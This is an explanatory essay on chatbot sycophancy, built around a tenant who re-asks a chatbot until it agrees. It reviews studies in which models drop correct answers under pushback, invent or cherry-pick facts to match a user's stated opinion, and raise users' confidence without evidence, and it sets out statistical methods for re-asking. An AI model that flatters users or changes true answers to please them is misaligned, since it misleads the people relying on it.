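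TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a more encouraging, informal test of GPT-6. The presenter, Mikah Sargent, challenged the model three times on the capital of Australia and three times on whether 51 is prime. It kept the correct answer all six times, even when he said he was getting frustrated. He then asked which of two friends was more to blame for a quarrel. After he pushed back twice without adding any facts about the quarrel, it still blamed the same friend, "though only slightly".

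Six pushes on two easy facts are too few to measure how often a model gives in. A model with a 10% chance of giving in at each push would still hold out through all six 53% of the time. The tenant may see something closer to the softened verdict on the quarrel, since legal questions often leave room for "it depends".

Illingworth ran a slightly larger test in late 2026, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only ChatGPT gave in, after he said he was a scientist. Developers can train models not to give in, which a later section covers.

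### When pushback corrects a real error

People ask "Are you sure?" because chatbots make mistakes, and asking sometimes helps. In Saadat and Nemzer's study, it led Gemini 3 Pro to correct seven wrong answers and change two right ones to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout also ended with slightly more right answers than they started with. With Gemini's rates, the tenant could be 83% sure after a switch to yes, so the 80% she gets by counting only the last answer would be about right.

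She should treat that 83% with caution, because it depends heavily on only two spoiled answers. If Gemini's true rate of dropping right answers were 4% instead of 1.2%, she should be only 59% confident. She also needs to know which kind of model she is using. Across all four models, "Are you sure?" corrected 35 answers and spoiled 89, and "You are wrong!" corrected 51 and spoiled 151. GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the answers spoiled by "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of those spoiled by "You are wrong!"

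Pushback probably works best when the model can check its own work. Redoing a calculation will often reveal a mistake, but a false fact from the training data has no steps to recheck. Tran took the 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked once to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer, which the user would have to know already, corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

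New evidence can help or harm a user who doesn't know the answer. Tran gave four small models a sentence from a document related to each question. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of these stubborn errors. Sentences that didn't contain it corrected 2% to 12%, and made the models abandon 22% to 70% of their correct answers. So the tenant could paste in a clause from her lease that doesn't settle the question and still get a different answer.

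Even a model that responds well to doubt can correct only the answers the user questions, and the tenant questions only the noes. Suppose 1,000 people with true claims and 1,000 with false ones ask the standard chatbot, and it wrongly tells 200 of the first group no and 200 of the second group yes. If everyone who got a no asks "Are you sure?" and the chatbot corrects errors at Gemini's rate, it will correct about 45 of the wrong noes. All 200 wrong yeses will remain, because the people who got them were satisfied and stopped. If they had also asked "Are you sure?", the chatbot would have corrected about 45 of those answers too.

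## What people do and how far their confidence rises

In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that the tenant stops at a yes and forgets the earlier noes. Psychologists have good evidence that people stop sooner when they get welcome news, but know much less about how people weigh the unwelcome answers they got first.

### Whether people stop when they like the answer

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who hoped to see green watched it for much longer before accepting the result, according to an account by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision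 Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

In a second experiment, participants turned over cards with damning information about a student's intelligence and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. When the tenant keeps asking after a no, she is acting like the participants who liked the student.

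Wanting an answer and expecting it are hard to separate. A patient may seek a second opinion on a dire diagnosis because the news is bad, or because the disease is rare and a mistake is therefore more likely. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) used a game in which the welcome and unwelcome answers were equally likely.

Players watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged which kind of factory they were in. Each factory made its own product 60% of the time and the other product 40% of the time, so each item had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Players could watch for as long as they liked. They gained points for a correct judgement and lost points for a wrong one. Each player had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points whenever the game placed them in that kind and lost points whenever it placed them in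 the other. This bonus did not depend on their answers, so they gained nothing by guessing the kind they hoped for.

The 84 players in the analysis still leaned towards the factory they had invested in. They watched fewer items and accepted weaker evidence before reaching the welcome conclusion. They mistook an unwelcome factory for a welcome one 31% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern.

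Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a belief as a point that moves between two thresholds as evidence comes in. The person decides when the point reaches a threshold. Wishful thinking could start the point closer to the welcome threshold or make it drift that way faster. The best-fitting version had both biases. The bias in the starting point was tiny, at 0.512 on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is neutral. The biased drift is harder to correct because it keeps adding to the error as evidence accumulates, while the starting point matters less.

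Even so, the bias did little harm to accuracy. The error rates imply that welcome conclusions were right about 71% of the time and unwelcome ones about 74% of the time, and Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which stopping early did little harm to a user who counted every answer. The stakes were very low, since 100 points were worth one cent, and the bias may be stronger in someone with more at stake, such as a tenant who needs her deposit back.

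Choosing when to stop can distort a person's evidence even if she doesn't care what the answer is. Coenen and Gureckis, in *The distorting effect of deciding to stop sampling*, had 276 people draw cards from 50 decks of red and blue cards. They could draw up to 24 cards per deck, and each card cost 5 cents of a possible $2 bonus. One group had to decide which colour was more common, and the other had to estimate the proportion. The first group drew fewer cards and often stopped when the first few matched, so many of their samples were entirely red or entirely blue.

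Someone who tosses a fair coin until one side is two ahead will stop after two tosses half the time, with both tosses the same. For the same reason, a user who stops once two chatbot answers agree will often have a unanimous record, even on a question where the chatbot is close to guessing.

It is less clear that such samples distort what people believe. In a second experiment, 58 people sampled the test answers of 100 students taught by two teachers, then rated each teacher's students overall. As before, stopping early made the samples more extreme, but Coenen and Gureckis found no significant effect on the ratings, perhaps because the study was too small. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* even found that people who chose when to stop sampling gave more moderate judgements of how two things were related than people who read a summary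 of the frequencies.

### How often people ask an AI again

TELUS Digital (2026), a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers, polled 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants. Sixty per cent had questioned an AI's answer more than once or twice, for example by asking "Are you sure?", but only 14% said the assistant had changed its answer. Of those, 25% thought the new answer was more accurate, 8% thought it less accurate, 40% saw no difference, and 26% couldn't tell which answer was right.

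The company released the poll with Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, and used both to argue that businesses need better training data. It had a commercial reason to show that questioning an AI doesn't help, but less reason to exaggerate how many people do it. The 14% looks low compared with the experiment, where "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 change at least 78 of 200 answers. Users may ask easier questions, or they may not notice or remember the changes.

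Chat logs are a more reliable record of what people type than their memories are. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used an AI model to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 4.8% of messages, the user repeated a request without adding anything. There were about 18 of these repeats for every 100 opening requests, though a few persistent users may account for many of them. In another 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with a clarification or some feedback.

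These figures miss some re-asking, because pressing a regenerate button sends no message and a question repeated in a new chat counts as an opening request. The figures also include many requests unrelated to testing a belief, such as asking for a better draft or working code.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers questions closer to the tenant's. It analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including about legal matters. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and an average of 15% of those in other areas. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users may push back more on topics where Claude is already more sycophantic, so pushback may not explain the whole difference.

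So people re-ask often enough for the habit to matter. But neither the poll nor the logs show how many wanted a particular answer, or how many stopped because they got it. Anthropic also notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### How agreement adds confidence without evidence

To measure how agreement affects belief, Batista and Griffiths asked people how confident they were before and after. They had first derived a result about users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot's examples for impartial evidence. In the derivation, an impartial chatbot draws each example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the user's guess were right.

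Suppose 1,000 tenants are each 60% sure that the 14-day deadline exists, and each asks for a past case. A case supports the deadline 80% of the time if the deadline exists and 20% if it doesn't. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so 600 tenants say the deadline exists and 400 say it doesn't. The sycophantic chatbot gives a supporting case to 480 of the first group and 80 of the second. Those 560 tenants become 86% sure and the other 440 drop to 27%, which leaves the average at exactly 60%.

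With an impartial chatbot, the average would rise to 74% if the deadline existed and fall to 39% if it didn't. With the sycophantic one it stays at 60% in both cases, because the examples depend only on what the tenants said. In general, if d₀ is what a user knew at first, d₁ is the new example and h is any hypothesis, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The examples turn up exactly as often as the users' own beliefs predict, so on average the users learn nothing.

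Individual tenants still grow more certain. Those who rose to 86% are now more likely to state the same guess again, which brings them more support. If this continues, about 600 tenants will end up almost certain that the deadline exists and about 400 almost certain that it doesn't, whatever the law is.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

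| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, which flattered participants but had no instructions about sequences, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

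The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses, but it raised confidence by only 5.4 points on average. Most of the gap in confidence between people who used it and people who saw random sequences arose because the random sequences sharply lowered confidence. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 14-2-8 knows at once that she is wrong. The default chatbot did harm mainly by not showing people such sequences.

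Batista and Griffiths had not listed the comparison between those two groups among their planned tests, so it was exploratory. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. This difference can't explain the result, because the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points if all the missing people had kept their original confidence.

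However, the puzzle makes mistakes hard to find because the obvious guess is a narrower version of the true rule. Every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so people can keep collecting confirmation without discovering that they are wrong. A tenant's claim about a deadline is easier to refute because a single reliable statement of the law is enough.

### Whether truthful chatbots or warnings protect a rational user

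Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of the claims as her opinion, and she is more likely to state a claim the more she believes it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. In impartial rounds, it reports one of them at random. In sycophantic rounds, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each rate and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

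At a sycophancy rate of 50%, an undecided user hears support for the truth 55% of the time. If her belief in the truth happens to fall below 40% early on, she states the false opinion so often that most of what she hears supports it. Her belief in the truth keeps falling, and the chatbot's support for the false claim grows.

With these settings, if conversations could go on forever, an unsuspecting user would become 99% sure of the false claim 0.8% of the time with an impartial chatbot, about 3% of the time at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and about 31% of the time at a rate of 50%. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced of the false claim, because their first opinion decided the outcome.

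In one of the two protections they tried, Chandra and colleagues stopped the chatbot from inventing facts, so it could only choose which true fact to report. This helped, but users still became convinced of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%. Two true facts often support different conclusions, and the chatbot could pick the one the user wanted to hear.

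Second, they told the user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so, which she had to infer from the conversation. This sharply reduced false convictions. The risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, but it declined at higher rates because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. When the chatbot was also limited to true facts, the forewarned user was misled more often than when it could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

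The forewarned user still faces a small risk. Her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, so Ville's inequality applies. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, her chance of becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most about 1%. As with the tenant who was unsure of q0, the chance can be higher with a particular chatbot. Real people are not ideal reasoners, so a warning may help them less than it helped her.

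The realistic sycophancy rate is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% from a 2025 study of several models. But Batista and Griffiths report that the models in that study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. A user with other sources of information would also have chances to correct herself, which the simulated user never had.

### What one conversation does to real people

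Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied agreement on a question people care about, whether they were in the right in a quarrel. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

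People who got the agreeable replies rated themselves as more in the right, by roughly 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no significant difference, and neither did whether people thought it came from a person or an AI.

These percentages compare people whose chatbot agreed with them to people whose chatbot didn't, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from agreement raising conviction and how much from criticism lowering it. Both effects matter for the tenant, because if a no would have lowered her confidence and she replaces it with a yes, she loses the correction and gains the encouragement.

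*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closest to measuring unearned confidence directly, because its questions had known answers. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions it got wrong.

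In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In the second experiment to offer live or recorded advice without payment, that share fell from 44% to 3%. A later experiment also recorded confidence, and some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Group | Average confidence (0 to 100) | Questions answered correctly |
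|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI available, no payment | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, paid for accuracy | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI available, paid for accuracy | 73.5 | 17% |

People's confidence was close to their accuracy without the AI, but exceeded it by 66 points with the AI, or by 57 points if they were paid. Payment made people consult the AI slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4) and they got more answers right, but it barely reduced their confidence.

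The 66-point rise is not an estimate of belief inflation in ordinary use, because people had no way to know that the AI would fail on these questions, and 76% confidence could be reasonable with an AI that is usually right. They also had no reason to prefer one answer over another. Still, Marcoccia and colleagues show that a single fluent answer can take people from admitting ignorance to being fairly sure, so a yes can be persuasive even on the first try.

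### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have let people re-ask an AI until it agreed and measured their confidence along the way. Everyone had three rounds in Batista and Griffiths' puzzle, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants saw one piece of advice per question. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from several AIs, which could disagree, and measured how it changed their confidence over 50 predictions, but the researchers chose how many AIs gave advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how certain people said they were of a choice after a conversation with a chatbot, not how they treated a series of answers.

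People probably take an AI's disagreement into account to some extent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' average confidence in their answers to the final questions fell from 95% to 81% after they discussed the questions with an AI assistant. But *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that prompting people to correct for their own one-sided searches had only a limited effect. A user who knows that she asked three times may therefore still not know how to adjust her confidence.

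The missing number is the weight that people give to the earlier noes. Call it w, where 1 means that a no counts in full and 0 means that the user forgets it. With the standard chatbot (q1 = 0.8, q0 = 0.2), a user whose first yes follows one or more noes would report

odds = starting odds × 4 × (1/4)^(w × number of earlier noes)

If an undecided user gets two noes and then a yes, she reports 80% when w is 0, 50% when w is 0.5 and 20% when w is 1. Only 20% is warranted, so her belief inflation is 60, 30 and 0 points respectively.

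An experiment could measure w with a chatbot programmed to have these agreement rates. Participants would first need practice questions with the right answers shown, to learn how reliable the chatbot was. They would need this feedback because *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that without it, an assistant's past helpfulness did not affect how much it persuaded people. Each participant would then judge a new claim. They would receive a bonus if it was true, as in the factory game, and a separate payment for accurate confidence. One group could ask up to five times and stop whenever they liked. Each member of a second group would see the same answers as someone in the first group but could not choose when to stop.

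The same confidence would be warranted in both groups, because when the agreement rates are known, the stopping rule doesn't change how much confidence a full record of answers justifies. Any difference in the groups' actual confidence would come from having chosen when to stop. Adding a third group, with the same freedom to re-ask but no bonus for a true claim, would show how much of that difference depends on wanting the AI to say yes.

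The experiment would not need to be very large. If half the claims were true and everyone asked until they got a yes or ran out of tries, about a third of participants would get a no first and a yes later. Suppose their confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is within the range Batista and Griffiths observed for changes in confidence. About 420 people per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the first two groups. A follow-up could use a real chatbot and let people argue with it, but researchers would first have to measure how often it switches to agreeing when a claim is true and when it is false.

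## How to ask again without inflating confidence

Nobody has measured how much weight people give to the noes they received before a yes, so a safe way of asking again shouldn't rely on people weighing them fairly from memory. The procedures below avoid this, starting with those that take the least effort. Except in the last part, the examples use the standard chatbot (q1 = 0.8, q0 = 0.2) and a tenant who starts at even odds.

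### Fix the number of tries and count every answer

The tenant can decide to ask three times, write down each answer, and stop regardless of the result. The table shows how confident she should be, first if the answers are independent and then if their correlation (ρ) is 0.5.

| Yeses out of three | Independent answers | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 88% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
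| 0 | 1.5% | 12% |

Counting every answer provides most of the protection against false confidence. Fixing the number of asks in advance also helps, because the stopping rule matters when a user doesn't know the AI's agreement rates, and she rarely does. She also doesn't have to decide after each no whether to ask again. Before she starts, she should decide whether "usually, but it depends" counts as a yes.

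The plan fails if she discards a set of three answers because she dislikes the result. A false claim wins a majority of three answers 10% of the time. If she asks for a second set whenever the first goes against her, and counts only the second, that rises to 20%.

### Keep the preferred answer out of the question

Counting answers does little good if the wording pushes them all the same way. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 yes-or-no questions about debatable topics, and on statements making the same claims. Two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and highest when the user expressed a firm conviction. So the tenant should ask "Must a landlord return a deposit within 14 days?" rather than write "I'm convinced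 he has to return it within 14 days."

In one study, having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another, which was given only the question, answered it. The topics had no clear right answers, so the study doesn't show that the replies became more accurate.

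The tenant should also start a new chat for each try, with any memory feature switched off. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could answer correctly. All three agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when it was stated over several rounds than when it was stated once.

The tenant can also check an answer by asking the question in both directions. She asks in one chat whether the landlord must return the deposit within 14 days, and in another whether he may keep it for longer. The agreeable model described earlier answers yes to 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If its two answers are independent, it will answer yes to both questions about 86% of the time. Two yeses cancel out, so her confidence should stay at 50%. If it answers yes to the first and no to the second, the likelihood ratio is (0.95 × 0.10)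 / (0.90 × 0.05), or 2.1, which raises her confidence to 68%. A single yes would have raised it only to 51%. With the standard chatbot, a yes and then a no would raise it to 94%.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) similarly used matched hints to measure how far six models follow the user. On quarrels taken from an online forum, averaged over many kinds of hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer about 1.3 times as often when the user hinted at it as when the user hinted against it. For Mistral Large 3, the ratio was about 3.3. Telling the models to ignore the user's premise helped some of them and made others worse. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had hinted the opposite worked better. This removed most of the effect, though it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, further in that direction.

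Neutral wording can't correct an error that the model repeats, so a model that has learned the wrong deadline may get both questions wrong.

### Use a sequential test

Three answers are more than some questions need and too few for others. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the answers determine the number of tries, but by a rule that treats yes and no alike. The user multiplies the likelihood ratios as the answers come in, and stops when the total rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CONSOL*, give the usual thresholds:

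upper = (1 − β) / α, lower = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim, and β is the tolerated chance of rejecting a true one. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

With the standard chatbot, a lead of two gives a ratio of 16, which is not enough, and a lead of three gives 64. The tenant therefore asks until either the yeses or the noes are three ahead. If she hears yes, no, yes, yes, yes, her ratio after each answer is 4, 1, 4, 16 and 64, and she accepts the claim.

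The betting game from earlier gives the error rate. If the claim is false, her £1 must still be worth £1 on average when she stops, and she stops with either £64 or 1/64 of a pound. If e is the chance of stopping with £64, then

64e + (1 − e)/64 = 1

so e is 1/65, or about 1.5%. The chance of rejecting a true claim is the same. Overshoot keeps both rates below 5%.

On average, each answer moves the lead 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 steps towards the truth. The final lead averages 2.9 steps in that direction, allowing for the occasional error, so she needs 2.9 / 0.6, or about 4.8 answers. She finishes after three answers 52% of the time and within nine about 95% of the time. A majority vote with a fixed number of answers would need eleven to be as accurate. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer answers on average than Wald's, provided the answers are independent and the agreement rates are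 right.

The tenant can estimate those rates by asking the chatbot about similar claims whose truth she can look up. It is better for her to ask about many claims once each than about a few claims repeatedly. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows that, for a fixed number of answers, this gives the most precise estimate of a model's average behaviour. At the correlation of 0.48 the paper reports for hard maths problems, an estimate from four claims asked ten times each would have 5.3 times the variance of one from forty claims asked once each.

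A small trial gives only a rough estimate of q0, the chance that the chatbot says yes to a false claim. If the chatbot says yes to 5 of 25 false claims, q0 could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. At 39%, a false claim would pass the test 21% of the time.

One alternative is a group-sequential design, which checks the results only at a few planned points, each with its own threshold for stopping, so the user knows the maximum number of tries. For example, the tenant could ask three times and stop if all the answers agree. If they don't, she would ask four more times and follow the majority of all seven. She would need at most seven answers, and 4.9 on average, but would be wrong 3.6% of the time.

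An e-value lets her test without knowing the agreement rates. Suppose she starts with £1 and bets half her money on yes each time, so a yes multiplies her money by 1.5 and a no halves it. If the chatbot says yes at most half the time, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. She would need eight yeses in a row to reach £20, compared with three in a row to finish Wald's test.

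Reaching £20 would show only that the chatbot tends to say yes to this question. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to certify that an answer chosen in advance is a model's most common one, but stresses that this doesn't guarantee the answer is correct. If the tenant asks an open question and picks a claim from the replies, Wald's basic test no longer applies. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that Wald's guarantee was not designed for hypotheses that shift with the data. The paper's method instead keeps a separate running e-value for each answer.

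### What correlated answers do to the test

The 1.5% error rate assumes that the answers are independent. When they are correlated, as in the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, the same test accepts a false claim 17% of the time. Waiting for a bigger lead hardly helps, because the chatbot's most common answer is wrong about that often.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe say that a sequential test remains valid for repeated, independent runs of one fixed question, as a test of what the model tends to answer. It is a mistake to read the result as evidence of the model's general reliability. They collected 30 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to each of 150 competition maths problems. An e-value test confirmed that the model had a majority answer on 24% of the problems, but across all 150, its most common answer was right only 38% of the time.

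A more cautious tenant can give less weight to each repeated answer. With ρ at 0.5, the first yes has a likelihood ratio of 4, a second yes in a row has 1.5 and a third has 1.27, so she would need 14 yeses in a row to reach 19 to 1. With ρ at 0.8, which is within the range Zhang and Martinez measured on easier questions, she would need about 22,000. If she started at even odds, one model's answers can't justify 95% confidence on most questions, however often she asks.

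She could instead ask different models and count one answer from each. If their errors correlate at 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, agreement among seven models would bring the odds to 19 to 1, but looking up the law would take less effort.

### Software that decides when to stop sampling

Developers often have a model answer a question many times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. To save money, some programs stop sampling once one answer is clearly ahead.

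The program ConSol applies Wald's test to the two most common answers. Lee and colleagues, who wrote it, compared it with taking 40 answers every time. On problems from a 2024 maths competition, OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting was right 90% of the time with either method, but ConSol used 85% less text. On hard science questions, with the model at its low setting, ConSol used 86% less text and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.7%.

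With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, ConSol in effect stops when the leading answer is three ahead of the runner-up. In one example this took 63 answers. Nine gave the correct result, and no other result appeared more than six times. Lee and colleagues warn that repeated checking can produce false positives, and they present Wald's test as the solution. But with these settings, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of them will get three ahead by chance after nine answers on average. ConSol would then wrongly treat it as the model's preferred answer. A lead of three gives the tenant strong evidence only because she assumes agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.2.

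Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use information about how the model answered earlier questions. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives its usual one with probability p, their rule is to stop when the lead reaches

log((1 − δ) / δ) / log(p / (1 − p))

rounded up, where δ is the acceptable chance of picking the less common answer. With p at 0.8 and δ at 5%, the result is 2.1, so the required lead is again three. For questions with more possible answers, the program counts the two most common ones and groups the rest together. Huang and colleagues prove that this is as efficient as counting every answer separately when the required confidence is very high and the probabilities of the answers are known.

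They also tested the method on common-sense questions, where it had to estimate those probabilities from other questions. When they required 99% confidence, the method needed an average of 5.1 answers from GPT-4o mini, while an older method needed 7.6. It found the model's most common answer 99.6% of the time, but the answer it chose was correct only 85.8% of the time.

Both programs stop when the answers are consistent, so three straight noes would end the process as quickly as three straight yeses. This keeps the tenant's preference from affecting when to stop, but it doesn't correct the model's own errors.

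### When the provider profits from extra answers

A stopping rule also depends on whoever carries it out. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a company that charges for each answer its model generates. The company can inflate the bill even though it publishes its stopping rule and shows the customer every answer it charges for.

Suppose the rule is to stop at a lead of three, and the first three answers are all yes. The company should stop, but it secretly generates a fourth answer, which is a no. It inserts the no before the last yes, so the record reads yes, yes, no, yes. The lead is now two, which seems to justify another try. If the next answer is a yes, the customer pays for five answers instead of three, and the record appears to follow the rule.

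Qiu and colleagues simulated this with answers from three small, openly available models. On competition maths problems, the median number of extra answers was between 3 and 5, but the average was between 70 and 101 because a few hard problems allowed much more padding. On easy maths problems, the median was zero. The simulated company also avoided detection by an auditor who checked each record for suspicious patterns and accepted a 10% risk of a false accusation. An auditor who combined evidence from many customers would have a better chance of catching it. The study shows that such overcharging is possible, but it did not test whether any company does it.

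A user who has a product repeat her question can't confirm from the record alone that the product followed the rule. If she repeats the question herself, she avoids this problem but has to resist her own wish to keep asking.

### Commit to a question before the next model exists

Researchers often preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect data. This protects less when the data come from a language model, because a researcher can try many prompts on it first and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers register the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a list of eligible future models, then run the study on the first eligible model that comes out. The researchers can't have tuned the prompt to that model, because it didn't exist when they registered the study.

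They followed their own procedure in March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven combinations of prompt and settings that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok. But six of the seven came from the calorie task, where many false results may have been due to chance, so the trial is too small to show that changing the model made the difference.

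The procedure causes little delay or loss of sensitivity. A researcher who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited two weeks on average for the next model. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the calorie data, a test on the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

A tenant who isn't in a hurry could do something similar by writing down a neutral question now and asking it once when she gets access to the next model. This would protect her from a wording that happened to work on the old model, but not from an error both models share.

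### Look for evidence outside the model

So far, the tenant has asked the chatbot for a verdict. She could instead ask which law sets the deadline, where to find it, and what exceptions would defeat her claim. Then she can read the law on an official website. Its text doesn't change with how often she asks or what she wants to hear. It does no harm to stop once she has found a rule that clearly covers her case.

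This is the only one of these procedures that can correct an error shared by every model, but it can still fail. The chatbot may invent a law, or cite a real one that applies in another country or has since changed. The tenant may also stop reading at the first sentence that supports her, so she should decide beforehand what text would prove her wrong and look for that too. If the law is unclear, a tenants' advice service can judge how it applies to her lease, provided she describes the facts without asking the adviser to confirm her view.

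### Repair a session that has already happened

A user who has already asked until she got a yes can still work out roughly how confident she should be. She first lists every try in order, including earlier versions of answers and tries in other chats or with other models, and notes what she changed and what answer she got each time. She counts all the answers unless she added a relevant fact along the way, such as the country she lives in. In that case she can set aside the answers from before she added it, because they were to a different question.

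Next she recalls how sure she was before the first answer. If the answers are independent, her warranted confidence follows from

odds = starting odds × (q1 / q0)^yeses × [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^noes

Suppose the tenant was 75% sure at first, got no, no, yes from the standard chatbot, and counted only the yes. She now reports 92%, but the formula gives 43%, so her confidence is 49 points too high. If the answers share errors and ρ is 0.5, the two noes count for less, so 67% is justified and she is 26 points too high. She probably doesn't know ρ, so she should work out both figures and treat them as a range.

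A user should give a yes that followed pushback a likelihood ratio of 1, unless she knows that the model changes its answer more readily for users who are right. She may also have forgotten how many noes there were. The table covers these cases for a tenant who started at 75% and now reports 92%.

| What she can reconstruct | Warranted, independent answers | Warranted, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two noes, then a yes after regenerating | 43% | 67% |
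| Two noes, then a yes after she complained | 16% | 33% |
| A no first, then a yes by the fifth try at the latest | 56% | 69% |

All of these figures are below the 75% she started with. If she can't reconstruct even this much, her confidence should be no higher than 75%, since she remembers getting at least one "no". She can then look up the deadline before writing to her landlord.

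## Changes to the interface

To repair a session, the tenant has to remember what she asked and what the model answered. The chat software already stores most of this, so a better interface could help. It could remind her of the times the model answered no, improve the model's agreement rates, or keep her from stopping as soon as she gets an answer she likes. The table shows which of these each design addresses and whether anyone has tested it on people.

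| Design | What it addresses | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|
| Tally of earlier answers | Forgotten noes | None known |
| Several answers at once | Forgotten noes and the stopping rule | Yes |
| Neutral "check this again" button | Agreement rates | None known |
| Broader answers | Agreement rates | Yes |
| Links to sources | None of the three, but they add outside evidence | Yes |
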